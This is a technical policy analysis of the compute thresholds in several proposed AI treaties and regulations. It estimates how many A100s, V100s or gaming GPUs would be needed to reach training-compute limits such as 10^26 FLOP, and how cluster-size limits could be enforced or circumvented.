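| Al Ramiah and colleagues, example figures | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days |
| Miotti draft, ban | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years |
| Miotti draft and ControlAI, licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre, verification and registration | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 290 days |
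| Scher draft, monitoring | 16 H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| Scher draft, ban on further training of older models | 16 H100s | 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| Scher draft, ban | 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |

The figures that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention are the least consistent with each other. If both limits applied, a cluster just under the limit on computing speed could pass the limit on total training compute in three days. However, they quote the figures as typical of regulatory proposals, not as a pair, and their own draft sets a limit only on total training compute.

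In the Miotti draft, *A Narrow Path*, the cap on cluster size limits a single site well before the cap on training compute does. A cluster at the 10^19 FLOP/s cap does 3.1×10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 1.3×10^26 in a year, so the draft effectively limits training at one site to about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of its stated training cap of 10^27. To reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need 325,000 H100s, 32 times as many as the cluster cap allows.

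The training cap is still needed, though. The plan is meant to hold for at least 20 years, and in that time an owner with one cluster at the size cap could reach 10^27 FLOP twice. If the cluster cap refers to 16-bit speed and the owner trains in 8-bit, the time to reach 10^27 FLOP falls from 7.9 years to about 4.5 on H100s and 3.3 on Rubins. Eight clusters at the cap, linked across eight sites, would reach it in a year. Only the training cap would stop them, unless the rules count the eight sites as one cluster.

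The draft's licensing limits are both a hundred times lower than its bans, so a cluster at the size limit would take the same time to reach the training limit in either case. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, proposes the same two licensing limits. A developer would need a licence to train above 10^25 FLOP, and a cloud company or data centre would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 101 H100s or little more than half a rack of GB300s. A single site that size would be too slow to reach 10^25 FLOP in a practical amount of time. ControlAI instead justifies the compute licence as a way to keep large-scale computing power from going into unregulated AI development. Owners would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. This makes sense if the worry is a customer who rents from 50 small providers at once,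 since each provider would have to know who the customer is.

The table omits Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s because it applies to inference. Koopmanschap and Barten list it next to the Miotti cap, but the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's proposal, Keep the Future Human, define the rate as the compute used to produce a model's next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model in steady use, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. Developers could still train on a faster cluster. A site as large as Colossus 2 could use the whole training allowance of 10^27 FLOP in 20 days without breaking the inference limit.

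Aguirre's limit for clusters is 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Chips in larger clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which receives data on their activity and approves further computation. This fits well with the rule that developers must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, because a cluster below the limit would need more than nine months to reach that total. Keep the Future Human would let an international agency lower the computation limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if that proves safe.

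### Why 16 H100s?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) explains its limit in more detail than other proposals do. Owners would have to keep clusters of more than 16 H100s in declared, monitored facilities. The limit has to be low enough that unmonitored chips can't do much, and high enough that ordinary people don't exceed it by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues add that smaller clusters are harder to find, which is one reason they didn't set the limit lower, though they say it may have to fall to eight.

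They also checked the number against their training limits. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic":

| Total | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% | 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 years | 2.0 years |

Fifty per cent of the 8-bit peak is higher than the 43% Patel and Nishball reached in short benchmarks, but a rule meant to hold against skilled evaders should assume a fast run. Scher and colleagues conclude from the first and last rows that people could pass the monitoring threshold with undeclared chips, but that reaching the ban threshold would be "somewhat impractical".

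The middle row shows a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. The draft agreement bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement, because many capable models are already public and can't be recalled. Sixteen undeclared H100s could exceed that limit in ten weeks. Limited memory would make this difficult for the largest models, but smaller public ones would fit. Lowering the cluster limit to eight H100s would only increase the time to twenty weeks.

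Sixteen H100s would need about 2,500 years to perform the 5×10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues justify so low a limit with a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in about six years 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 5×10^26 now. The cluster limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years, and would soon have to cover home computers. This is largely why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms.

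### How the 16-H100 limit applies to other chips

The full draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOPS in 16-bit, or an equal score on the export-control measure, which multiplies speed by bit width. By that definition, 60 A100s count as 19 H100-equivalents, which is over the limit.

They would be over it anyway, because the draft also limits memory. A set of chips is covered if it has more than 1,280 GB in total, as much as 16 H100s, even if it is slow. The fewest chips that exceed each limit are:

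| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By memory |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 51 | 17 |
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 17 | 10 |
| B200 | 8 | 8 |
| GB300 | 7 | 5 |
| Rubin | 4 | 5 |

The memory rule cuts the number of A100s allowed by two-thirds. The number of Rubins allowed again depends on the format used to calculate their export-control score. Two Rubins already exceed the limit if the score is based on their 8-bit speed, and the draft doesn't specify which format to use when a chip's score differs between formats.

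### Pooling small clusters

How well a limit on cluster size works depends on how it defines a cluster. In the standard case, 10^24 FLOP takes 325 H100s, so 21 sites with 16 H100s each, all legal on their own, could together reach the Scher draft's threshold for banned training in 90 days.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on the same job. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. That threshold would not cover training methods that synchronize rarely, since Google has trained a model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Only the clause about working on the same job would cover such a run, and an inspector has to know about the job to apply it.

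The memory limit is meant to make distributed training harder, and it has some effect. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet, and each participant needed at least eight B200s, which is just over the draft agreement's limits on both speed and memory. The agreement would have required every participant to move into a monitored facility, but not if each had used only seven B200s.

### Small clusters are hard to find, and large ones are fast

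Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reliably reveal a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW, whose cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of its size. One image classifier recognized every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Someone deliberately hiding a site might be able to conceal 10,000 H100s or more.

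The Miotti cap of 10^19 FLOP/s is therefore close to the smallest cluster that satellites are likely to find, if it consists of H100s. But 2,500 Rubins reach the same speed and need only about 6 MW. To enforce the limits of 10^17 FLOP/s and 16 H100s, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a version of the Scher draft with the same 16-H100 limit, suggests that a treaty could start with the easy cases. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to declare and centralize them, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller clusters would follow.

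The Scher draft lets declared sites be any size, so a large one could break the training ban before inspectors arrive. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 would pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 minutes. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but only clusters below about 58,000 H100s would take that long to break the ban. For larger sites, the agreement depends on inspectors who are already there and can have the power cut. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place may give other countries too little time to react, but accept that risk so that people can keep using current AI models. Under the Miotti cap, the largest legal cluster would take almost three days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

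## Could A100s reach 10^26 FLOP?

A100s could reach 10^26 FLOP. The cluster that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 would have taken just over a year. Finishing in 90 days would take about 103,000 A100s, at least four times as many as GPT-4's run used.

### GPT-4 as a precedent

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's hardware or training compute, and the best-known figures come from SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong's 2023 article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, is mostly behind a paywall, but *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that repeats details from the paid part, gives 2.15×10^25 FLOP on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. A year later, Patel and Nishball gave the same total and duration but about 20,000 A100s.

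Utilization follows from these numbers:

- 25,000 A100s: 32% for 100 days, 35% for 90 days
- 20,000 A100s: 40% for 100 days, 44% for 90 days

*GPT-4 Tokens* gives 32–36% and attributes the low figure partly to an "absurd number of failures" that forced the run to restart from saved checkpoints. Patel co-wrote both articles, so the two accounts aren't independent. The later one doesn't explain why the number of chips fell.

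The compute total is probably more reliable than the number of chips. Details that circulated in 2023 also put GPT-4 at about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. The parameter rule turns these into 2.2×10^25 FLOP without any assumption about hardware. In 2024 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that a model with trillions of parameters would take 3×10^25 FLOP, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. If he meant GPT-4, 20,000 A100s would have needed 56–62% utilization, which is hard to believe for a run with so many failures. With 25,000 A100s, the run would have needed 45–49%.

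Training with 10^26 FLOP would take 4.65 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 took between 43 and 60 million A100-hours, depending on the account. At the same efficiency, a 10^26 FLOP run would take 200 to 280 million A100-hours, or 93,000 to 129,000 A100s running for 90 days. The standard case of 103,000 A100s falls within this range. It drops to 52,000 if training lasts 180 days and to about 25,000 if it lasts a year.

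### Is the chip good enough?

Nothing about the A100 itself prevents a run of this size. It supports 16-bit arithmetic, the format used in the standard case, and the chips together have plenty of memory. Patel and Nishball calculate that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes up as much as 10.8 terabytes during training, counting the parameters and the running averages that the training software keeps for each of them. About 135 A100s with 80 GB each could hold that, and this run would use 103,000.

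The links between chips are also fast enough. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI split each matrix across eight A100s, the most that Nvidia's fast links could connect, and spread the layers over 15 such groups. One copy of the model therefore occupied 120 chips. A cluster of 25,000 chips had room for about 200 copies, and one of 103,000 would have room for about 860. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs of dense models on A100s and found a ceiling 300 times higher than 10^26 FLOP.

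Measured speeds support the assumption of 40% utilization, though on far fewer chips. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues ran training steps of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 52% of peak in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). That figure includes operations repeated to save memory; without them, it would be about 39%. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips of the A100's generation, only slightly below the 59.1% it reached on fewer chips with the same batch size.

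The A100's main weakness is that it has no 8-bit floating-point mode. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit, but an H100 training in 8-bit replaces 5.5 A100s, so 18,600 H100s are enough for 10^26 FLOP. The A100 can do 8-bit *integer* arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed. If integer training made a whole run 1.75 times as fast, the same speedup used to calculate the H100 figure, about 59,000 A100s would be enough. But the large published 8-bit runs, such as DeepSeek-V3, used floating point, so integer training at this scale would be a very expensive experiment.

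### What the run would cost

The next table compares the same 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on three generations of chips, all in 16-bit at 40%:

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 103,000 | 32,500 | 14,300 |
| Servers with eight chips | 12,900 | 4,100 | 1,800 |
| Chip-hours | 223 million | 70 million | 31 million |
| Facility power | 134 MW | 66 MW | 41 MW |
| Electricity used | 217 GWh | 107 GWh | 66 GWh |
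| Cost of electricity | $17 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| Price of a new cluster | $1.5–2.5 billion | $1.0–1.2 billion | $760 million |
| Unexpected stops | 2,700–7,500 | 1,400 | about 1,000 |

The estimate of stops for the B200 assumes that it fails at the same rate as Reflection's GB300s. Electricity is the smallest difference, since choosing A100s over H100s adds only about $9 million to the electricity bill.

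Anyone buying A100s today would probably buy them second-hand, so second-hand prices matter more than those in the table. Epoch AI assumes that GPU prices fall by 30% a year, which roughly matches reports that A100s sold for half their original price two years after release. If that has continued, an A100 that cost $12,000 in 2023 now costs about $4,100, and 103,000 of them would cost $420 million. Epoch AI reports that Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 in 2024. At that price, 14,300 new B200s would cost $430 million to $570 million, so the A100s would cost no more in total than the B200s.

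A new site for the A100s would cost about $1.1 billion. This uses Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power for land, buildings and utilities, and IT power makes up about 96 MW of the A100s' 134 MW. A complete B200 cluster and its building would together cost as much, so a developer who had to build a new site would gain nothing by using A100s, even if the chips were free.

For an owner whose A100s are already installed, the cash cost of the run is mostly electricity, staff and repairs. But the owner also gives up the chance to rent out the chips or use the power for newer ones. *GPT-4 Tokens* assumes that an A100 rents for $1 an hour, which makes the run's 223 million hours worth $223 million. The rent would have to fall to 37 cents an hour to match the $82 million cost of running the same job on owned H100s, and to 23 cents to match GB200s. If the owner of a 134 MW site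 filled it with B200s, it could do more than three runs of 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days.

A100s are even slower compared with newer sites. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-size runs a month at 16-bit speeds. At that rate, Fairwater would reach 10^26 FLOP in six days.

### Would so many old chips keep running?

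*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* reports 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on Meta's research cluster of 16,000 A100s and 2.3 on its cluster of 8,000. The run in the table takes 1.16 million server-days, so it would have a failure every 17 minutes at the first rate and every 48 minutes at the second. A100s fail about as often per chip-hour as the H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1, but the run needs three times as many A100s as it would H100s.

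The same researchers derive a formula for the share of time that a job spends on useful training:

share ≈ [1 − (restart time + half the interval between saves) ÷ time between failures] ÷ [1 + time per save ÷ interval between saves]

If a restart takes five minutes and saving a copy of the model takes another five, a cluster of 103,000 A100s that saves at the best interval would train for 54% of the time at the lower failure rate and about 24% at the higher one. The formula becomes unreliable when failures come that quickly, so the 24% figure is a rough guide. For 25,000 A100s, the formula gives 62–77%, which makes the complaint about GPT-4's failures easy to believe.

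A good developer can avoid most of this loss. In 2024 Patel and Nishball wrote that most leading laboratories no longer returned to a saved copy after every failure. Instead, they kept spare servers running. When a server failed, a spare copied the model's current state from other chips' memory, which takes a few seconds and loses at most one training step. If each failure stopped the run for two minutes in all, 7,500 failures would add 10 days to the 90-day run. Ten-minute stops would add 52 days.

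Failure rates also vary a lot over time. On Meta's larger cluster, they ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year, because of a faulty driver at one time and a few servers with bad network links at another. The chips are now several years older, and nobody has published failure rates for A100s of that age.

### How many A100s there are, and where

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 896,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, plus another 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. The estimate excludes sales before 2022, although the first A100s shipped in June 2020.

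An older estimate from Epoch AI is much higher. It put the combined performance of working chips from the A100's generation at 8.2×10^20 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, equal to 2.6 million A100s. The years missing from the newer estimate explain some of the gap, since the older one already included about a million A100s in use by early 2022. The rest is probably because the older estimate started from known clusters, which made up only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, and assumed that the unknown ones contained the same mix of chips.

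Any count of the A100s that still work is a guess. The older estimate assumes that a GPU lasts five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. On that assumption, about 700,000 of the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 would still work in December 2026, or nearly two million using the higher estimate. Owners also switch off some chips that still work. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which tracks clusters from public sources, lists no new A100 clusters under construction, and State of AI Report notes that operators are retiring several existing ones.

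Many people still use A100s, though. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that 15,300 AI papers will mention the A100 this year, more than any other chip and about as many as last year. Paper counts are weak evidence about large fleets, but they do suggest that the chips haven't been scrapped. Even if only 700,000 are left, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need just 15% of them.

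The largest documented clusters are far smaller than that. At 40% utilization, they would need the following times:

| Cluster | A100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's for GPT-4 (estimates) | 20,000–25,000 | 37–46 days | 12–15 months |
| Meta's Research SuperCluster | 16,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| Leonardo, Italy | 13,824 | 67 days | 22 months |
| Perlmutter, United States | 7,168 | 129 days | 3.5 years |
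| Polaris, United States | 2,240 | 14 months | 11 years |
| All clusters in the index together | 43,784 | 21 days | 7 months |

All the A100s in the index, joined into one cluster, would fall well short of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But the index contains only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023. It leaves out OpenAI's cluster and ByteDance's, which had more than 10,000 chips of this generation in September 2023. Cloud companies rarely publish how many chips they have. A cluster of 50,000 A100s could exist without appearing in any public list, but I'd expect some trace of one with 103,000, because it would draw as much power as a large modern data centre.

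### What stands in the way

The A100 is adequate and enough of them exist, so the obstacle is gathering them in one place. Nobody seems to have done this, and the reason is economic. By the time developers were building clusters of 100,000 chips, they could buy H100s. xAI's first 100,000 chips at Colossus show that a network of that size can work, but those chips were three times as fast as A100s.

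The economic argument doesn't apply to a developer who can't get newer chips, or who avoids buying them so as not to attract attention. Such a developer could also accept a longer training run. At 50% utilization, which ByteDance exceeded, 41,000 A100s reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days and 20,300 reach it in a year. Eight linked sites the size of Leonardo could reach it in about 84 days at 40% utilization, though the model would learn somewhat less from the same compute. An inspector who finds 20,000 A100s therefore can't dismiss them as obsolete, and needs to know how long they have been running the same job.

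The 121,000 A800s that Nvidia sold in China would be just enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if one developer had them all. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 2.6 times as fast, so a Chinese developer would more likely use that.

A100s can clearly reach 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,300 does so in 90 days, using about 13 MW, and Meta's and Leonardo's clusters are both large enough. Epoch AI counts the original GPT-4 among the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

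A run of 10^27 FLOP is impractical on A100s. Finishing it in 90 days would take 1.03 million chips, slightly more than all the A100s and A800s Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023. At Meta's failure rates, a server would fail every two to five minutes. A year-long run would still take 254,000 chips, ten times the higher estimate of the number used to train GPT-4.

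## Could V100s or gaming GPUs reach 10^26 FLOP?

In the standard case, 10^26 FLOP takes about 257,000 V100s, two and a half times as many chips as with A100s. A developer who had that many could probably do it, but would have no good economic reason to. The newest gaming GPUs are faster than a V100, but they have little memory and no fast links between chips, so training a large dense model on them in 90 days looks infeasible with published methods.

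| Chip | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Power of the chips at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 25,700 | 257,000 | 2.6 million | 77 MW |
| RTX 3090 | 45,000 | 450,000 | 4.5 million | 158 MW |
| RTX 4090 | 19,500 | 195,000 | 1.9 million | 88 MW |
| RTX 5090 | 15,300 | 153,000 | 1.5 million | 88 MW |
| H100, for comparison | 3,250 | 32,500 | 325,000 | 23 MW |

### Summit, worked through

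The V100 count rises to 343,000 if utilization is 30% instead of 40%. The count also depends on the version of the chip. NVIDIA (2019) lists 16-bit speeds from 112 TFLOPS for the PCIe card to 130 TFLOPS for the V100S. At 40% utilization, it would take 287,000 PCIe cards or 247,000 V100S cards.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100s and drew 13 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. At 40% utilization:

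- 27,648 chips × 125×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 1.38×10^18 FLOP/s
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 1.38×10^18 FLOP/s = 7.2×10^7 seconds, or 2.3 years

Summit, unlike most clusters, has been measured with nearly every chip in use. Laanait, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems*, trained one network on 27,600 of its V100s to reconstruct materials from electron microscope data. They also report the speed an earlier team reached in 2018 when training a network on climate simulations. *Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019) gives a third figure, from a search that tested many separate networks at once.

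| Basis | Speed (FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 1.38×10^18 | 40% | 2.3 years |
| Assumed | 1.04×10^18 | 30% | 3.1 years |
| Climate network, 2018 | 0.99×10^18 | 29% | 3.2 years |
| Microscope network, 2019 | 1.54×10^18 | 45% | 2.1 years |
| Many separate networks, 2019 | 1.30×10^18 | 38% | 2.4 years |

The measurements fall on both sides of the standard 40%, but they somewhat overstate how well V100s would perform in a large training run. The microscope network had only 220 million parameters, so each chip could hold a full copy of it, and the training runs lasted at most 2,000 steps, or about half an hour. The climate team exchanged corrections only every second step.

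Summit, which shut down in November 2024, could have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 84 days. With six V100s per node, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have used 93 million node-hours. OLCF (2024), the facility that ran Summit, reports that the machine provided over 200 million node-hours in almost six years, so the run would have taken nearly half of a total that many scientists shared.

Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would take more than nine supercomputers the size of Summit. At Summit's 470 W per V100, they would draw about 121 MW. That much power could run almost 42,000 B200s, enough to complete nearly three such runs in the same 90 days.

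### Training without BF16

The V100's 16-bit format is FP16, which has three more fraction bits than BF16, the format Nvidia added with the A100, but three fewer exponent bits. Its largest value is therefore only 65,504, so large intermediate results can overflow. Anything much below 6×10^-8 becomes zero, so small corrections to the parameters can be lost.

The usual remedy for vanishing corrections is loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which makes every correction larger by the same factor, then divides the corrections by that constant before changing the parameters. A correction of 10^-8 would round to zero in FP16, but 128 times that value survives. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) tested this on a language model and found that the FP16 run drifted away from the 32-bit run after 300,000 steps without scaling, but matched it with a factor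 of 128.

Larger models have caused more trouble. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, reports that earlier experiments training a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s broke down and could not recover. The developers suspected FP16 was the cause. They trained the final model in BF16 on A100s, and the problem went away. Because the chips changed too, this doesn't prove that FP16 was at fault, but it fits what engineers know about the two formats.

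FP16 can also make a model worse even when the training run succeeds. The developers of the open RedPajama-INCITE models trained them on Summit and had to use lower learning rates (smaller changes to the parameters at each step) to keep training stable. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Meta's Llama 7B on one set of benchmarks, and attributes the gap partly to FP16 and partly to differences in the training data.

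### What developers have trained on V100s

RedPajama-INCITE's largest model was trained on a trillion tokens with 3,072 V100s. The parameter rule puts its training compute at 4.2×10^22 FLOP, about 1/2,400 of 10^26. Its developers split each copy of this fairly small model across 24 chips, and found that they could not use more chips without enlarging the batch, which would have hurt training. They also describe the connections between nodes on Summit, the supercomputer they used, as slow.

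The best-known V100 model, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, is much larger. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.2×10^23 FLOP, about 1/320 of 10^26. Narayanan and colleagues put the number of GPUs at roughly 10,000. At 40% utilization, that many V100s would train GPT-3 in about a week but need more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

So FP16 does not rule out models with well over 100 billion parameters. RedPajama's batch limit wouldn't prevent a 10^26 FLOP run either, because it applied to batches of 4 million tokens, and longer runs can use batches ten times that size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's ceiling for training a dense model on V100s is 30 times 10^26 FLOP. However, if V100s fail as often as Meta's A100s did, a cluster of 257,000 would have a failure every 7 to 19 minutes.

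### How fast gaming cards train

Nvidia advertises 330 TFLOPS for the RTX 4090 in dense 16-bit arithmetic, slightly more than for an A100, but that figure is for products added up in 16 bits. Training needs 32-bit running sums because 16-bit sums would lose small products, and with 32-bit sums the speed falls to 165 TFLOPS. In FP16, for example, repeatedly adding 1 has no effect once the sum reaches 2,048, because the next value the format can represent is 2,050.

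*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit on the RTX 5090 as artificial. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card of the same generation with a similar power rating, reaches 504 TFLOPS, compared with 210 for the RTX 5090. It also rents for six times the paper's estimate of the RTX 5090's hourly cost.

Gaming cards reach a high share of this reduced peak. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen et al., 2025) trained Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s in eight servers. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) reached 65–75% of the peak in 16-bit with four RTX 4090s in one workstation, depending on model size.

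| RTX 4090 test, 16-bit | TFLOPS per card | Share of 165 | Cards for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 66 | 40% | 195,000 |
| 32 billion parameters, 4 cards | 107 | 65% | 120,000 |
| 34 billion parameters, 64 cards | 102 | 61% | 127,000 |
| 13 billion parameters, 64 cards | 116 | 70% | 111,000 |

The percentages are high partly because slow arithmetic leaves more time to move data. Schultheis and Alistarh saw slightly better utilization on the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti than on the RTX 4090. The 5060 Ti has a third of the 4090's speed but the same connection to the rest of the computer.

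Sun and colleagues report the last result as 35% utilization because they divide by the advertised peak of 330 teraFLOP/s. Combining their 35% with a peak of 165 teraFLOP/s gives 222,000 cards, which is twice the right number.

Sun and colleagues ran only 100 steps and averaged the last ten, so their figures don't account for failures or show how 100,000 cards would perform together. The standard 40% is a fairer guess for a large cluster, if such a cluster works at all.

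Training in 8-bit is faster on newer gaming cards. Schultheis and Alistarh measured a speedup of about 50% on four RTX 4090s with their larger models. Luo and colleagues trained mostly in 8-bit and got 238 TFLOPS from each of 24 RTX 5090s, more than the card's 16-bit peak. Speed per card fell to 192 TFLOPS with 96 cards, partly because they spent a larger share of each step exchanging gradients. At that speed, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 67,000 cards.

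### How many cards does one copy of a model need?

During training, the chips store much more than the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues' memory figures for a 34-billion-parameter model work out to 16 bytes per parameter. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, which reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 42 trillion tokens, the usual way to divide up those bytes gives:

- parameters in 16 bits: 2 bytes each, 0.8 TB
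- corrections in 16 bits: 2 bytes each, 0.8 TB
- a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits: 4 bytes each, 1.6 TB
- two running averages of past corrections in 32 bits: 8 bytes each, 3.2 TB

The total is 6.4 TB, but developers can reduce it. Schultheis and Alistarh halve the memory for the master copy and the averages by storing both in 16 bits.

A card can't devote all its memory to these numbers, since it also needs room for intermediate results and software. On Sun and colleagues' 24 GB cards, the model's data took about 15 GB. If other chips can use the same share of their memory, one copy of the 400-billion-parameter model occupies:

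| Chip | Memory available | Each copy stores all 6.4 TB | Copies share the master copy and averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 10 GB | 640 | 160 |
| RTX 3090 or 4090, 24 GB | 15 GB | 427 | 107 |
| RTX 5090 or V100, 32 GB | 20 GB | 320 | 80 |
| H100, 80 GB | 50 GB | 128 | 32 |

The last column is the realistic one because, in a cluster with hundreds of copies, each needs to hold only a small slice of the master copy and averages, which leaves 1.6 TB for the parameters and corrections.

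Mixture-of-experts models make the shortage worse, since the chips have to store every expert. DeepSeek-V3 would occupy about 180 RTX 4090s per copy.

### Why slow links matter so much

Together, 195,000 RTX 4090s have ample memory, but spreading one copy of the model over 107 cards is difficult. H100s or V100s in the same server can split each matrix between them over fast links. Sun and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both ruled out splitting matrices this way on gaming cards because it needs too much communication. Recent gaming cards normally can't send data directly to each other over PCIe, so everything passes through the computer's main memory. Luo and colleagues enabled direct transfers with a modified driver, which raised the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 GB/s. Nvidia doesn't support such changes.

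That leaves pipeline parallelism, with about one layer of the model on each card. The 195,000 cards would hold about 1,800 copies of the model. If the copies share a batch of 46.1 million tokens, the size Marin used, each copy gets about three sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. With only three sequences passing through 107 stages, each card would be idle 97% of the time.

Sun and colleagues' method cuts each text into slices that follow one another through the pipeline. With 16 slices per text, the cards would still be idle about two-thirds of the time. More cards wouldn't help, because they would hold more copies of the model and each copy would get even fewer texts.

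The network between servers is a second bottleneck. A 90-day run of this model at that batch size leaves 8.6 seconds per step. In each step, every card has to send about 15 GB of corrections and updated parameters, or 120 GB for a server with eight cards. Sending this over Sun and colleagues' 100 Gbit/s connections would take 9.6 seconds, longer than the step. At the 400 Gbit/s that Luo and colleagues installed, it would take at least 2.4 seconds, some of which could overlap with calculation.

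Both problems are smaller in a longer run. In a year, 48,000 RTX 4090s do as much work as 195,000 in 90 days. They hold 450 copies of the model, each copy gets 12 or 13 texts, and the idle share falls to about a third. Reducing the 61% utilization that Sun and colleagues measured with their largest model by a third gives about 40%, so the standard utilization is at least conceivable for a year-long run.

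Another approach keeps the model in the computer's main memory and sends each layer to the card when needed. Schultheis and Alistarh trained their 32-billion-parameter model this way on four cards. *MegaTrain* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 57 TFLOPS on one RTX A6000, a 48 GB professional card, in a workstation with 251 GB of main memory. At that speed, one card would take 56,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a single card is limited more by speed than by memory.

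Main memory also limits the size of the model that can be trained. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) used a server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 GB of main memory to train all the parameters of its smaller models, but only a small set of added parameters for a model with 235 billion. Training all of that model's parameters would need 3.8 TB by the budget above.

In a large cluster, this approach also shifts the load to the network. Two such servers could just about hold the 1.6 TB for one copy of the 400-billion-parameter model, but each would have to send 800 GB per step. That takes 16 seconds at 400 Gbit/s, almost twice as long as a step in the 90-day run. Methods that synchronize only every few hundred steps would reduce network traffic, but the model would learn somewhat less.

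Small models avoid most of these problems, but training them takes far less than 10^26 FLOP. A model with 32 billion parameters would have to train on 520 trillion tokens to reach that amount.

### Price, power and licence

Gaming cards can be cheaper than data-center GPUs, even after counting electricity. Sun and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for a server with eight RTX 4090s and $150,000 for one with eight A100s. Two RTX 4090s do about as much work as one A100 but use more power. At 10 cents per kWh, the researchers calculate that an A100 cluster would take 24 years to make up its higher price through lower electricity bills.

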